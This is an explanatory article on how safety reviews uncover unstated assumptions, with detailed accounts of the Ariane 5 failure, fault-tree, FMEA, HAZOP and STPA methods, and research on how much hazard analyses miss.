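# Finding Unstated Assumptions in Safety Risk Reviews: Pre-mortems, Red Teams and Assumption Registers

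## What an unstated assumption is and where a safety review can catch it

In a safety review, engineers and managers examine a system before it is used, work out how it could cause harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nuclear, aerospace and chemical companies have run such reviews for decades, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. The conclusion of every review depends on premises, such as that a valve closes within two seconds or that operators notice an alarm. Reviewers write down some of these premises and check them. An unstated assumption is a premise that the conclusion depends on but that no reviewer has written down, so nobody has to defend it.

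*Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), from the research institute RAND, traces many of an organisation's unwelcome surprises to assumptions that its leaders had not anticipated or had "forgotten" they were making. Safety engineers and risk managers use several techniques to find such assumptions. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. A red team is a group of outsiders told to attack the plan. An assumption register is a list, kept up to date, of what a review takes for granted.

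### The steps of a safety review

Industries divide safety reviews differently, but six steps recur. A team describes the system and its intended use, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each and chooses safeguards. Other people then check the work, and someone with authority to decide accepts or refuses the remaining risk. *System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for military equipment, splits the process into eight elements in much the same order.

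The Department defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes death, injury, illness or damage. For example, fuel vapour in an empty tank is a hazard, and an explosion of that vapour would be a mishap. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. A safeguard, which the Department calls a mitigation measure, removes the hazard or, failing that, makes the mishap less likely or less severe. The Department ranks safeguards from most to least effective: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the risk, protective devices, warning systems, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective clothing.

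Teams list hazards with procedures such as fault trees and hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). A fault tree works back from an unwanted event to its causes. In a HAZOP, the team applies guide words such as "more" and "reverse" to each part of a process. Assumptions can enter at this stage or any other.

A single assumption can greatly change an estimate of risk. Under the Department's scheme, a mishap that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. If engineers expect it to happen sometime in the life of the item, the risk is High. If they judge it so unlikely that it may never happen, the risk is Medium, two grades lower. A mistaken assumption about how often some condition arises can therefore lower the rating without any change to the system. It can also remove a check, because the Department requires the formal agreement of a users' representative only for Serious and High risks.

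In many industries, the review contributes to a safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, ASEMS, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The ministry expects an early safety case to rest on several assumptions and advises projects to put them in a separate document, so that people who know the subject can review them well before the safety case report appears. It also tells projects to keep trying to refute the argument throughout the system's life, and it accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion.

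Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. They say a safety case usually goes wrong by becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the project team already believed. Their remedy is to base the case on risk management from the start of development.

AI developers have recently taken up the idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines also have a second person look for flaws in the argument and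 write a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to one unprotected number in software carried over from Ariane 4.

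Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference unit, a device that measures attitude and movement. An identical second unit ran alongside as a back-up. Part of the software in both units aligned them before launch and had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane models, this overlap let the launch team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, and they used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The project kept it so that the software would stay common with earlier models, and the board presumed this was because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

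During those 40 seconds the software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. An integer of that size cannot exceed 32,767. The value stayed below that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the conversion failed in the back-up unit and the processor shut down, as the specification required after any software exception. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The back-up gave no protection because it ran the same software. This is called common-cause failure, in which one fault disables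 safeguards that designers had counted as independent.

Engineers had looked for this type of error. They analysed every operation that could raise a software exception and found seven variables at risk of a failed conversion. They protected only four, because the processor's workload was capped at 80 per cent and they reasoned that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Partners at several contractual levels agreed. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this reasoning, and found that the partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. The board concluded that the large volume of documentation left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from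 any external review".

The same omission affected the tests. The supplier tested the unit rigorously under environmental conditions beyond those it expected on Ariane 5, but never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, which were missing from the specification. The project also simulated many complete flights, including off-nominal trajectories and equipment failures, but used software models in place of the inertial units. The original test plan had included the real units. The project reversed that decision in 1992, partly because it considered the units fully qualified already and partly because the test signals could not match their precision. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but still saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for a new launcher.

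The board called the review process a contributory factor in the loss. It recommended that the project identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and check them against the equipment's restrictions on use. It also wanted outside reviewers to weigh "the substance of arguments" instead of confirming that checks had taken place. The board had strong evidence that a realistic ground test would have exposed the fault, because simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the whole failure. No comparable trial shows that outside reviewers would have found it. The board knew by then which variable to look at, and it conceded that such design errors are hard to detect in advance.

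### Four kinds of assumption

The board did not classify assumptions, but its findings supply an example, or something close to one, of each of four kinds.

Some assumptions are written down and tested. One example is the assumption that the inertial unit could withstand the physical environment of a launch, which the supplier tested. Such an assumption may no longer hold when engineers move a component to a new system, so the test record has to include the conditions the test covered.

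Other assumptions are written down but untested. The closest example is the claim that system simulations did not need the real hardware because the unit had been qualified on its own. The project gave this as a reason for its 1992 decision, so a reviewer who read the reasons could have objected. The project had not tested the unit under Ariane 5 conditions.

A third group is premises that the team shares but has not written down. The partners all accepted that horizontal bias would stay within range. Some document may have recorded their reasoning, since the board called the assumption obscured rather than absent, but the effect on an outsider reading the code was much the same. The shutdown rule also rested on a broader belief that software was correct until someone showed it to be faulty, so the project designed its back-ups for random hardware failures.

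Finally, there are assumptions that nobody has noticed. The flight was safe only if the alignment software did no harm after lift-off, and the board found that the reviewers had not realised what might follow from leaving it on. Asking the team to list its assumptions would probably not have revealed this one.

Of the four kinds of assumption, only those that are shared but unwritten and those that are unnoticed count as unstated here. Any of the four can be load-bearing, meaning that the review's conclusion would change if the assumption were false.

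### Where each method enters the review

A team runs a pre-mortem while listing hazards, once there is a plan to criticise. The leader declares that the project has failed, and each member writes down why. Gallop writes in *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018) that this makes it safe to question assumptions and raise risks that might otherwise go unaddressed.

At the checking step, a red team from outside the project attacks its plan, premises or defences. Model red-teaming, or probing an AI model for harmful behaviour, is different because it may not test the risk review's premises.

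The team opens an assumption register at the first step, when describing the system, and keeps it open after managers have accepted the risk. Each entry records an assumption, its owner, the grounds for it, the effect if it is false and a warning sign to watch for.

In principle, the methods should therefore find different kinds of assumption. A register can list only assumptions that somebody has already noticed. A pre-mortem may draw out what team members know but have not said, though the Ariane partners, who had all agreed about horizontal bias, might have agreed again. Outsiders on a red team do not share the team's habits of thought, but they also know less about the system and may never find the relevant line of code.

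### Four levels of evidence

Advocates of a method can mean quite different things when they call it effective. Four levels of evidence keep the claims apart:

1. **More concerns.** People who use the method write down more possible problems than people who do not.
2. **Real and important concerns.** Independent experts rate the problems as serious, or researchers match them to the causes of actual accidents.
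3. **A changed design or decision.** Someone adds a safeguard, orders a test or delays a launch because of what the method turned up.
4. **Less harm.** Projects that use the method have fewer or milder accidents than comparable projects that do not.

Gallop's study, for example, compared pre-mortems with brainstorming on a plan for a technology upgrade and found the pre-mortem superior in three hypothesis tests. It compared the quality of the groups' output using surveys of the participants and an expert panel, so it offers evidence at the second level at most.

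Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The exception analysis on Ariane 5 identified seven variables at risk, and engineers changed the code to protect four of them, a result at the third level. One of the three variables left unprotected caused the loss of the launcher.

Researchers rarely measure the fourth level, mainly because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one project in a hundred ends in an accident and a method halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a study would need about 4,700 projects with the method and as many without it. Few industries run that many comparable projects, and a company would hesitate to withhold a promising check from half of them.

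Prevented accidents are also hard to count. The Ariane board remarked that reviews in a programme of that size successfully handle "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures, and nobody can say which of them would have destroyed a rocket. Comparisons between organisations are hard to interpret too, because those that adopt a new method may already be more careful than the rest, or may have just had an accident.

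Organisations also tend to change many things at once. Six days after the loss of flight 501, before the inquiry board had started work, ESA announced in *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996) that it and the French space agency CNES would strengthen the launcher's qualification review and set up specialised audits. The board later made fourteen recommendations, including fuller simulations and switching off the alignment function at lift-off. With so many changes, an investigator could not work out how much the search for implicit assumptions had contributed, even from a long run of successful flights afterwards.

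## How assumptions enter fault trees and other hazard analyses

A hazard analysis is a systematic procedure for listing hazards, their causes and their safeguards. Reviewers use this list to estimate risks and decide whether to accept them, so they tend to overlook causes that aren't on it. Besides fault tree analysis (FTA) and HAZOP, engineers commonly use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they examine components one at a time and ask how each can fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer procedure for finding unsafe commands, including those that cause harm while every part works as designed.

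*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviewed all four for Finland's nuclear safety research programme. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) is much more critical of the older methods. Thomas later co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he is not neutral, but most of his objections concern steps that Teikari describes in the same way.

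| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What analysts usually take as given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | One unwanted event, a description of the system, failure data | Combinations of failures that cause the event, often with a probability | The choice of event, the system boundary, independent failures |
| FMEA | A list of components and their functions | A worksheet of failures, effects and remedies | A correct design, one failure at a time |
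| HAZOP | Design drawings divided into sections | A record of deviations, causes, safeguards and recommendations | Accurate drawings, a correct design, safeguards that work |
| STPA | A list of losses and hazards, a diagram of who or what controls each process | Unsafe commands, the scenarios behind them, safety requirements | A complete list of losses, an accurate control diagram |

### Fault tree analysis

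Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, to find the combinations of component failures that could cause an accident such as an unintended launch.

The analyst begins by choosing the top event, which is the outcome to be explained, such as a release of radiation. The analyst then sets the scope by deciding which faults count, where the system ends, and how finely to divide it. A pump, for example, can be a single item or a set of valves and pipes. The analyst next asks what could cause the top event, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at basic events that need no further division. Gates join the levels and show whether any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above (an OR gate) or all of them have to happen (an AND gate).

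The analyst extracts the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. These are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. Teikari's example has two pumps that deliver water to a tank, either of which is enough alone. Each pump can fail in four ways, and the supply fails only if both pumps do, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets, each pairing a fault in one pump with a fault in the other. Where failure data exist, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and combines the results into a probability for the top event. The multiplication is valid only if the basic events are independent.

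This procedure doesn't identify the top event, so analysts need another way to decide which events need a tree. An unwise boundary for the analysis can do just as much damage as a missed top event. Teikari gives the hypothetical example of analysts who assume that a nuclear plant always has external power and therefore ignore the loss of both the grid and the emergency supply. The Fukushima plant in Japan lost its off-site power and its diesel generators in 2011, and Thomas points out that the two losses had common causes.

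Analysts draw the branches of a fault tree from their own knowledge. Thomas reproduces part of a tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in which the analysts asked why an air traffic controller might not perceive that two aircraft were on conflicting paths. They included a missing alert and an alert mistaken for a false alarm, but left out an alert that the controller does not see. They also stopped at "false alarm" without asking why a controller might think so, for instance because the system had already given too many. FTA has no rule for when to stop, and Thomas observes that analysts often stop when the causes are no longer obvious. They commonly put software in a single box marked "software failure", which is too general for a programmer to act on.

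### A tank that can overfill

The independence premise is easiest to see in an invented example. A storage tank has a level controller, which closes the inlet valve when the tank is full, and a high-level trip, which shuts off the flow if the controller fails and the liquid keeps rising. Level control fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The trip fails on one demand in 100. The analyst makes "tank overfills" the top event and joins the two failures with an AND gate:

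0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 overfills a year

That is one overfill in 1,000 years. Now suppose that a fifth of the control failures come from a level sensor that also feeds the trip. When this sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller keeps filling the tank and the trip does nothing. These failures, 0.02 a year, all end in an overfill. The other 0.08 a year still have to get past the trip:

0.02 + 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0208 overfills a year

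The tank now overfills about once in 48 years, roughly 21 times as often as the analyst calculated. The analyst's arithmetic was right, but it relied on a false assumption that the two events were independent. The analyst made that assumption by drawing the events as separate boxes under an AND gate, and may never have written it down for somebody to check.

A fault tree can represent the shared sensor perfectly well. Let S stand for a failure of the shared sensor, C for any other control failure and T for any other trip failure, with "+" meaning "or" and "×" meaning "and". An overfill needs a failure on each side:

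(S + C) × (S + T) = S + C × T

The sensor is now a minimal cut set by itself. But the analyst can draw the tree this way only after learning that both devices share the sensor, perhaps from a wiring diagram or a technician.

If s is the share of control failures that also disable the trip, and q is the trip's own chance of failing, the true rate is 1 + s(1 − q)/q times the estimate that assumes independence. With q at 0.01, the rate roughly doubles if just one control failure in 100 also disables the trip. The factor grows as q shrinks, so the independence assumption matters most for safeguards that appear most reliable.

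The mistake also leads people to spend money on the wrong improvement. A trip ten times as reliable would cut the first estimate from 0.001 to 0.0001 overfills a year, so it looks well worth buying. Once the shared sensor is counted, the same trip would cut the rate by only about 3 per cent, from 0.0208 to 0.02008, while a second sensor would cut it far more.

An analyst might instead add an alarm and an operator who closes the valve by hand nine times out of ten. This again divides the calculated risk by ten. If the alarm uses the shared sensor, however, the operator gets no warning when that sensor fails. Thomas objects more generally to treating people as components with a fixed failure rate, because what they do depends on what they know. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, workers followed the required procedure and reported a successful pressure test. They did not know that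 earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading invalid.

### Safeguards that fail together

Common-cause failures often involve something too ordinary to appear in a description of the safeguards. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for several safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, cite the fire as an example of a typical way experts become overconfident about a design.

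A hazard can also disable the safeguard against it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The valves in the aircraft's smoke-removal system needed power from a unit that shut down because of the battery malfunction, so the system could not direct smoke out of the aircraft effectively.

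On the space shuttle Challenger, each booster joint had a primary rubber seal and a back-up, and engineers originally believed the two were independent. Low temperature and mechanical pressure affected both, and both failed in the 1986 accident. NASA's Marshall centre had proposed reclassifying the joint as non-redundant, but engineers at Thiokol, the contractor, disagreed. Thomas notes that the official status eventually changed, yet the issue remained an important factor in the accident. The shuttle flew even though people had written the assumption down, argued about it and corrected it on paper.

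In 1976 the physicist John Holdren, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, concluded that a serious error in the safety analysis of nuclear power was so likely that it made the tiny calculated probability of an accident meaningless. The tank example shows how a possible error changes a calculated rate. If reviewers see a 1 in 20 chance that the trip shares a sensor in the way described above, the expected rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.0208, or about 0.002 overfills a year, double the calculated figure. Despite this large correction, the calculation is still useful for comparing one tank design with another.

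Holdren's argument is much stronger when the claimed probability is very small. If an analysis puts the probability of an accident at one in a billion per year, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 10,000, the possible error alone contributes 100 times the claimed risk. When the claimed risk is that low, reviewers learn more from testing the premises than from refining the failure rates.

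### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA starts from the components and works upwards. The team first draws a diagram of the system's functions, so that everyone has the same understanding of how the system works. They list the ways each part can fail, often by brainstorming, and record the causes and effects of each failure on a worksheet. Then they decide on corrective action. In Thomas's sample worksheet, dirt or corrosion can make a valve stick closed, so no water flows. A variant called FMECA adds a criticality rating, which combines the severity of each effect with its probability.

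This procedure is fairly good at finding the tank's hidden fault. When the team reaches the level sensor, it asks what happens if the sensor sticks at a normal reading. Anyone who follows the signal to both the controller and the trip will find the overfill. But the team may split the work by subsystem, so that one worksheet covers the sensor as part of level control, another covers the trip, and nobody traces the signal between them.

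FMEA is weaker on combinations of failures. The team considers one failure at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires both a control failure and an independent trip failure. FTA was designed to analyze such combinations.

A deeper limitation is that these analyses define failure as a part not doing what its designers intended, so the team assumes that the intention was right. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an indicator lamp wrongly suggested that a relief valve was closed, and a gauge wrongly suggested that the reactor had enough water. Thomas writes that both instruments met their requirements and worked exactly as designed. A team that asked only how the lamp could break would have had no reason to record that a working lamp could mislead the operators. Software failures are also hard to anticipate. Engineers know how valves wear out, but Teikari says that the failure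 modes of software components are generally unknown, and finding them depends on the judgement of experienced programmers.

An organisation may prefer one hazard analysis method for reasons that have little to do with what the method finds. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a reliability calculation once produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from further quantitative analysis, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident.

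### Hazard and operability study

A HAZOP team starts from a drawing of the design, usually a diagram of the pipes and instruments if the design is for a chemical plant. The team states what each part is supposed to do and sets the boundaries of the study. Before the meetings, someone divides the plant into sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe, and combines guide words with physical quantities to produce deviations. For example, "more" and "level" give "high level", and "reverse" and "flow" give "reverse flow".

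The team then works through every deviation in every section. It describes the consequences and, if they could include an accident, lists the causes and existing safeguards. It decides whether the safeguards are adequate and, if not, recommends changes. Managers use the record to judge whether the plant is acceptable as it stands. Teikari expects the whole study to take several weeks.

Unlike FTA, HAZOP gives the team a systematic set of questions, one of which would cover "high level" in the storage tank. One cause is a sensor that reads too low, and the obvious safeguard is the high-level trip. The team will count the trip as adequate protection unless someone notices that it uses the same sensor. If the drawing shows two sensors but a contractor installed only one, even a careful reading of the drawing will not reveal the problem.

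Engineers in South Korea adapted the method to the software of a reactor protection system. For the most serious hazard, a failure to signal a shutdown when one is needed, Teikari reproduces a list of 19 software modules and 20 questions to ask about each, or 380 questions in all. One is what happens if a sensor value is within its normal range but wrong, which is the same fault as in the tank. Another is about a wrong data type or size, which is close to the fault that destroyed Ariane 5.

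The Ariane engineers had in effect asked this question and got the answer wrong. A guide word can make a team consider a deviation, but the team still relies on its own beliefs to judge whether the deviation can happen and what would stop it. HAZOP teams also define deviations by comparison with the intended operation, so, as in FMEA, they can treat an error in the intended operation itself as normal.

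### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA grew out of accidents in which no component had failed. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. These signals were expected but were left out of the software requirements. By their account, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

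The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. In Thomas's example of automatic train doors, the hazards are that the doors close on a person, open when the train is away from a platform, or stay shut when people need to escape. The analyst then draws a control diagram, which shows each controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. A controller can be a person or software.

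For each command, the analyst looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- Nobody gives or follows a command that safety requires.
- A controller gives a command that creates a hazard.
- A safe command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- A safe command stops too soon or continues too long.

Whether a command is safe depends on the circumstances. Opening a train's doors is safe at a platform but dangerous while the train is moving. If a fire breaks out while the train is stopped between stations, both opening the doors and keeping them shut are hazardous, so the designers have to decide which hazard takes priority. The analyst turns the unsafe commands into safety requirements and then looks for scenarios that could violate them. A common cause of violations is a false process model, meaning the controller's picture of the situation is wrong.

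In the tank example, one unsafe command is a missing one, where the trip does not shut off the flow when the level is too high. To explain it, the analyst asks where the trip gets its level reading and follows the control diagram back to the shared sensor. If the diagram is accurate, this finds the fault more directly than a guide word does.

An analyst using STPA can examine only the commands and feedback that appear on the control diagram, and real organisations have channels of control that nobody draws. Leveson and Thomas therefore go too far when they say that including software and operators ensures coverage of all potential causal factors. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery in 2005, operators bypassed the standard venting system. Thomas reports that supervisors had encouraged the bypass because it shortened the start-up and had worked many times before. An analyst who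 drew the diagram from the written procedures would have missed the supervisors' instruction, though interviews with the night shift might have revealed it. Comparisons between STPA and older methods have to account for differences in the information each team receives.

### Whether people notice a missing branch

A reviewer can check the sums and question the entries in a finished analysis, but noticing a missing entry is much harder. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using a tree for the event "a car fails to start".

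The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh was labelled "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a tree missing three of the six main branches. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

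Cars still break down for the reasons removed from a diagram, so people who saw a shortened tree should have added the removed branches' share of breakdowns to "all other problems". The researchers calculated the correct figure by adding the shares that the full-tree group had given to the removed branches and to "all other problems". They also repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

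| Group | People | Share "all other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | – | 7.8% |
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 29 | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 26 | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | – | 6.0% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 16 | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. Among those whose tree lacked starting, ignition and mischief, the battery's share was 43.2 per cent, up from 26.4 per cent with the full tree. If they had simply forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the full-tree answers for the rest, the battery would have received the same 43.2 per cent and "all other problems" 12.8 per cent. They gave "all other problems" 14.0 per cent, which was hardly better. The group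 without battery, fuel and engine did somewhat better, perhaps because a car tree with no battery looks odd.

The mechanics adjusted for the shortened tree more than the students did, although Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as laypeople. The mechanics should have added 38.1 percentage points to "all other problems" and added 15.5, or 41 per cent of the correct amount. Students with the same tree added 16 per cent of the correct amount. With only 29 mechanics the comparison is rough, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people with more knowledge of the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust completely.

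In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely, so an incomplete analysis can make a system look safer to the person who has to approve it. The researchers also found that people assigned about 30 per cent more of the blame to a given set of problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference.

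The experiments are limited because the "correct" shares came from other people's estimates, which nobody compared with breakdown records. The participants also judged a diagram that someone else had drawn, as a reviewer does, so the results are weaker evidence about engineers who build a tree themselves with drawings and failure data available.

People may neglect the missing branches for several reasons. They may judge by the causes that come easily to mind, and a visible branch brings its causes to mind. Psychologists call this effect availability. People may also file a cause from a missing branch under a visible one, because some causes fit more than one branch. A corroded battery cable, for example, could belong under "battery" or "starting system". Or people may reasonably trust the tree to include everything important, in which case a small "all other" share reflects confidence in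 its designer.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether availability, ambiguity and credibility explain why people neglect causes missing from a fault tree. They varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and separately observed how people generated causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates. Ambiguity made the estimates worse where the designer could not remove it from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the neglect, although the participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain. Warning people that the tree may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to be enough, and participants in the original study had already received such a warning.

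Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) studied the same bias in managers and considered a more active remedy, in which people list more causes themselves. This fits the availability explanation, because people are less likely to overlook a cause they have just written down. But the remedy works only for causes that people can think of. A team that has never seen the tank's wiring could add a dozen causes of overfilling and still leave out the shared sensor.

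## How much hazard analyses miss

Every hazard analysis leaves something out. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. The omissions are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards. Researchers instead compare an analysis with accidents that happened, or they have several teams analyse the same system separately, then compare the teams' lists.

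*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) measured both validity and reliability. Validity is the share of hazards in accident reports that a method also finds. Reliability is the share of the hazards found by all teams combined that one team finds. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises Suokas's results for HAZOP. Validity was 71 per cent. Reliability reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies, and fell as low as 50 per cent when he also counted the events and standing conditions that lead to accidents. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas attributed the omissions partly to the search procedures, which work more like rules of thumb than methods with a guaranteed result.

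### Contributors to real accidents

For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988), Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They evaluated HAZOP, FMEA and two methods that pay more attention to people. One is action error analysis, in which a team takes each step of an operating procedure and asks what happens if the operator does it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. The other is the management oversight and risk tree, a large branching checklist that includes management failures.

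Evaluators judged which contributors to each incident the methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant. The overall validity was 0.55, meaning they judged that the methods would have missed nearly half of the contributors. The figure was 0.66 for physical contributors, 0.49 for human ones and 0.33 for those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The evaluators expected the methods to cover management and information mainly in general terms. An analysis might mention poor communication, for instance, but not the message that one shift failed to pass to the next.

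These figures are the evaluators' judgments of what the methods would have found, not records of what earlier analyses of the plants did find. The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a cause look easier to foresee, and they assumed that somebody had analysed the whole plant. Both would raise the figures. But the plants' ordinary checks had presumably already dealt with many obvious hazards, so the remaining causes were probably harder than average to find. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the overall result is no more precise than "about half".

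### A plant followed from design to start-up

In Denmark, the Risø National Laboratory and the chemical company Grindsted Products analysed the risks of a distillation unit while Grindsted was designing it. When the unit started up, they recorded what their analysis had missed. The unit separated methanol, a flammable liquid, from another product. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, wanted to measure completeness, the proportion of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds.

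The team identified about 200 significant hazards that somebody could have found from the diagrams. It used several methods in turn:

| Methods used so far | Share of these hazards found |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| HAZOP and action error analysis | 99% |
| The same, plus a checklist based on some 2,000 past accidents | 99.5% |
| The same, plus checks by the safety officer | 100% |

The team found about 20 more hazards only during commissioning, when it could inspect and run the finished plant. The work on paper had therefore found about 90 per cent of the total. HAZOP alone accounts for about 70 of the 220 hazards, or 32 per cent.

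HAZOP did badly here partly because the operating procedures weren't available when the team used it. The unit processed its material in batches, so the right position for a valve changed from one step to the next. The team considered whether valves might fail, but often overlooked that an operator might open a valve by mistake or forget to close it. The team found most of these problems when it went through the procedure's 15 steps one by one.

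The additional action error analysis was worth the time. HAZOP took about 25 person-hours, including work outside the meetings, and the action error analysis took 45. Each produced nearly three new hazards per person-hour. Researchers should therefore compare a pre-mortem or a red team with a second conventional analysis that takes the same amount of time. Almost any sensible addition will look impressive if they compare it only with a HAZOP alone.

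Longer lists aren't necessarily better, so Taylor and colleagues also measured discrimination, the share of identified hazards that turn out to be real. About 90 per cent of theirs still appeared significant after construction. Few studies of hazard identification provide both figures, though these come from one highly automated plant and a team that judged its own work. The total also includes only hazards the team had found by the end of commissioning, so any that emerged later would lower the 90 per cent.

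Two of the problems at start-up involved hazards that the team had noticed. In one, the team knew that the product could freeze in the condenser and block it. They considered this unimportant because the cooling water should normally have been warmer than the product's freezing point, and a burst disc would relieve any excess pressure. But the water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages were more frequent than the team had assumed. This hazard would count as a success in a tally of identified hazards, even though the team had dismissed it because of a false assumption.

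The other problem was more dangerous. The team had required that no single failure should release liquid from the plant. Just before start-up, it discovered that one fault in the controller's output circuits could open the drain valve under the distillation kettle at any time, even when the kettle held boiling methanol. The team had met this fault before and changed some of the interlocks, the devices that block unsafe actions. But the action sheet was ambiguous and the partial fix made the problem seem smaller, so nobody finished solving it. A completed hazard analysis can therefore leave people wrongly believing that they have dealt with a hazard. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse its solutions again after adopting them.

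### Two contractors and one set of requirements

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to compare independent teams because the UK Ministry of Defence had paid two rival contractors to design the same equipment to the same user requirements and safety standard. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks, 344 hours and 350 hours.

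An independent safety auditor compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them at the end.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards on the two lists combined | 56 | 46 |
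| Estimated total, including hazards on neither list | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimated total comes from capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then make a second catch later. If half of the second catch have tags, the tagged animals probably make up about half of the population.

The same reasoning works for hazards. At the end of the phase, Contractor 1 had listed 35 of Contractor 2's 41 hazards, or 85 per cent. If those 41 are a fair sample of all the hazards, Contractor 1 found about 85 per cent of the whole set too. Its own 40 hazards are then 85 per cent of the total, N. With N1 and N2 for the lengths of the two lists and N12 for the number of hazards they share:

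N = N1 × N2 / N12 = 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9

The two contractors had listed 46 different hazards between them, so the estimate implies that they had both missed only about one. At the midpoint, the formula gave an estimate of 11 or 12 hazards missing from both lists. The midpoint figures in the table exclude some optional features that the ministry later abandoned. With those features included, the estimated total was 83.6 hazards, compared with 64 on the combined lists.

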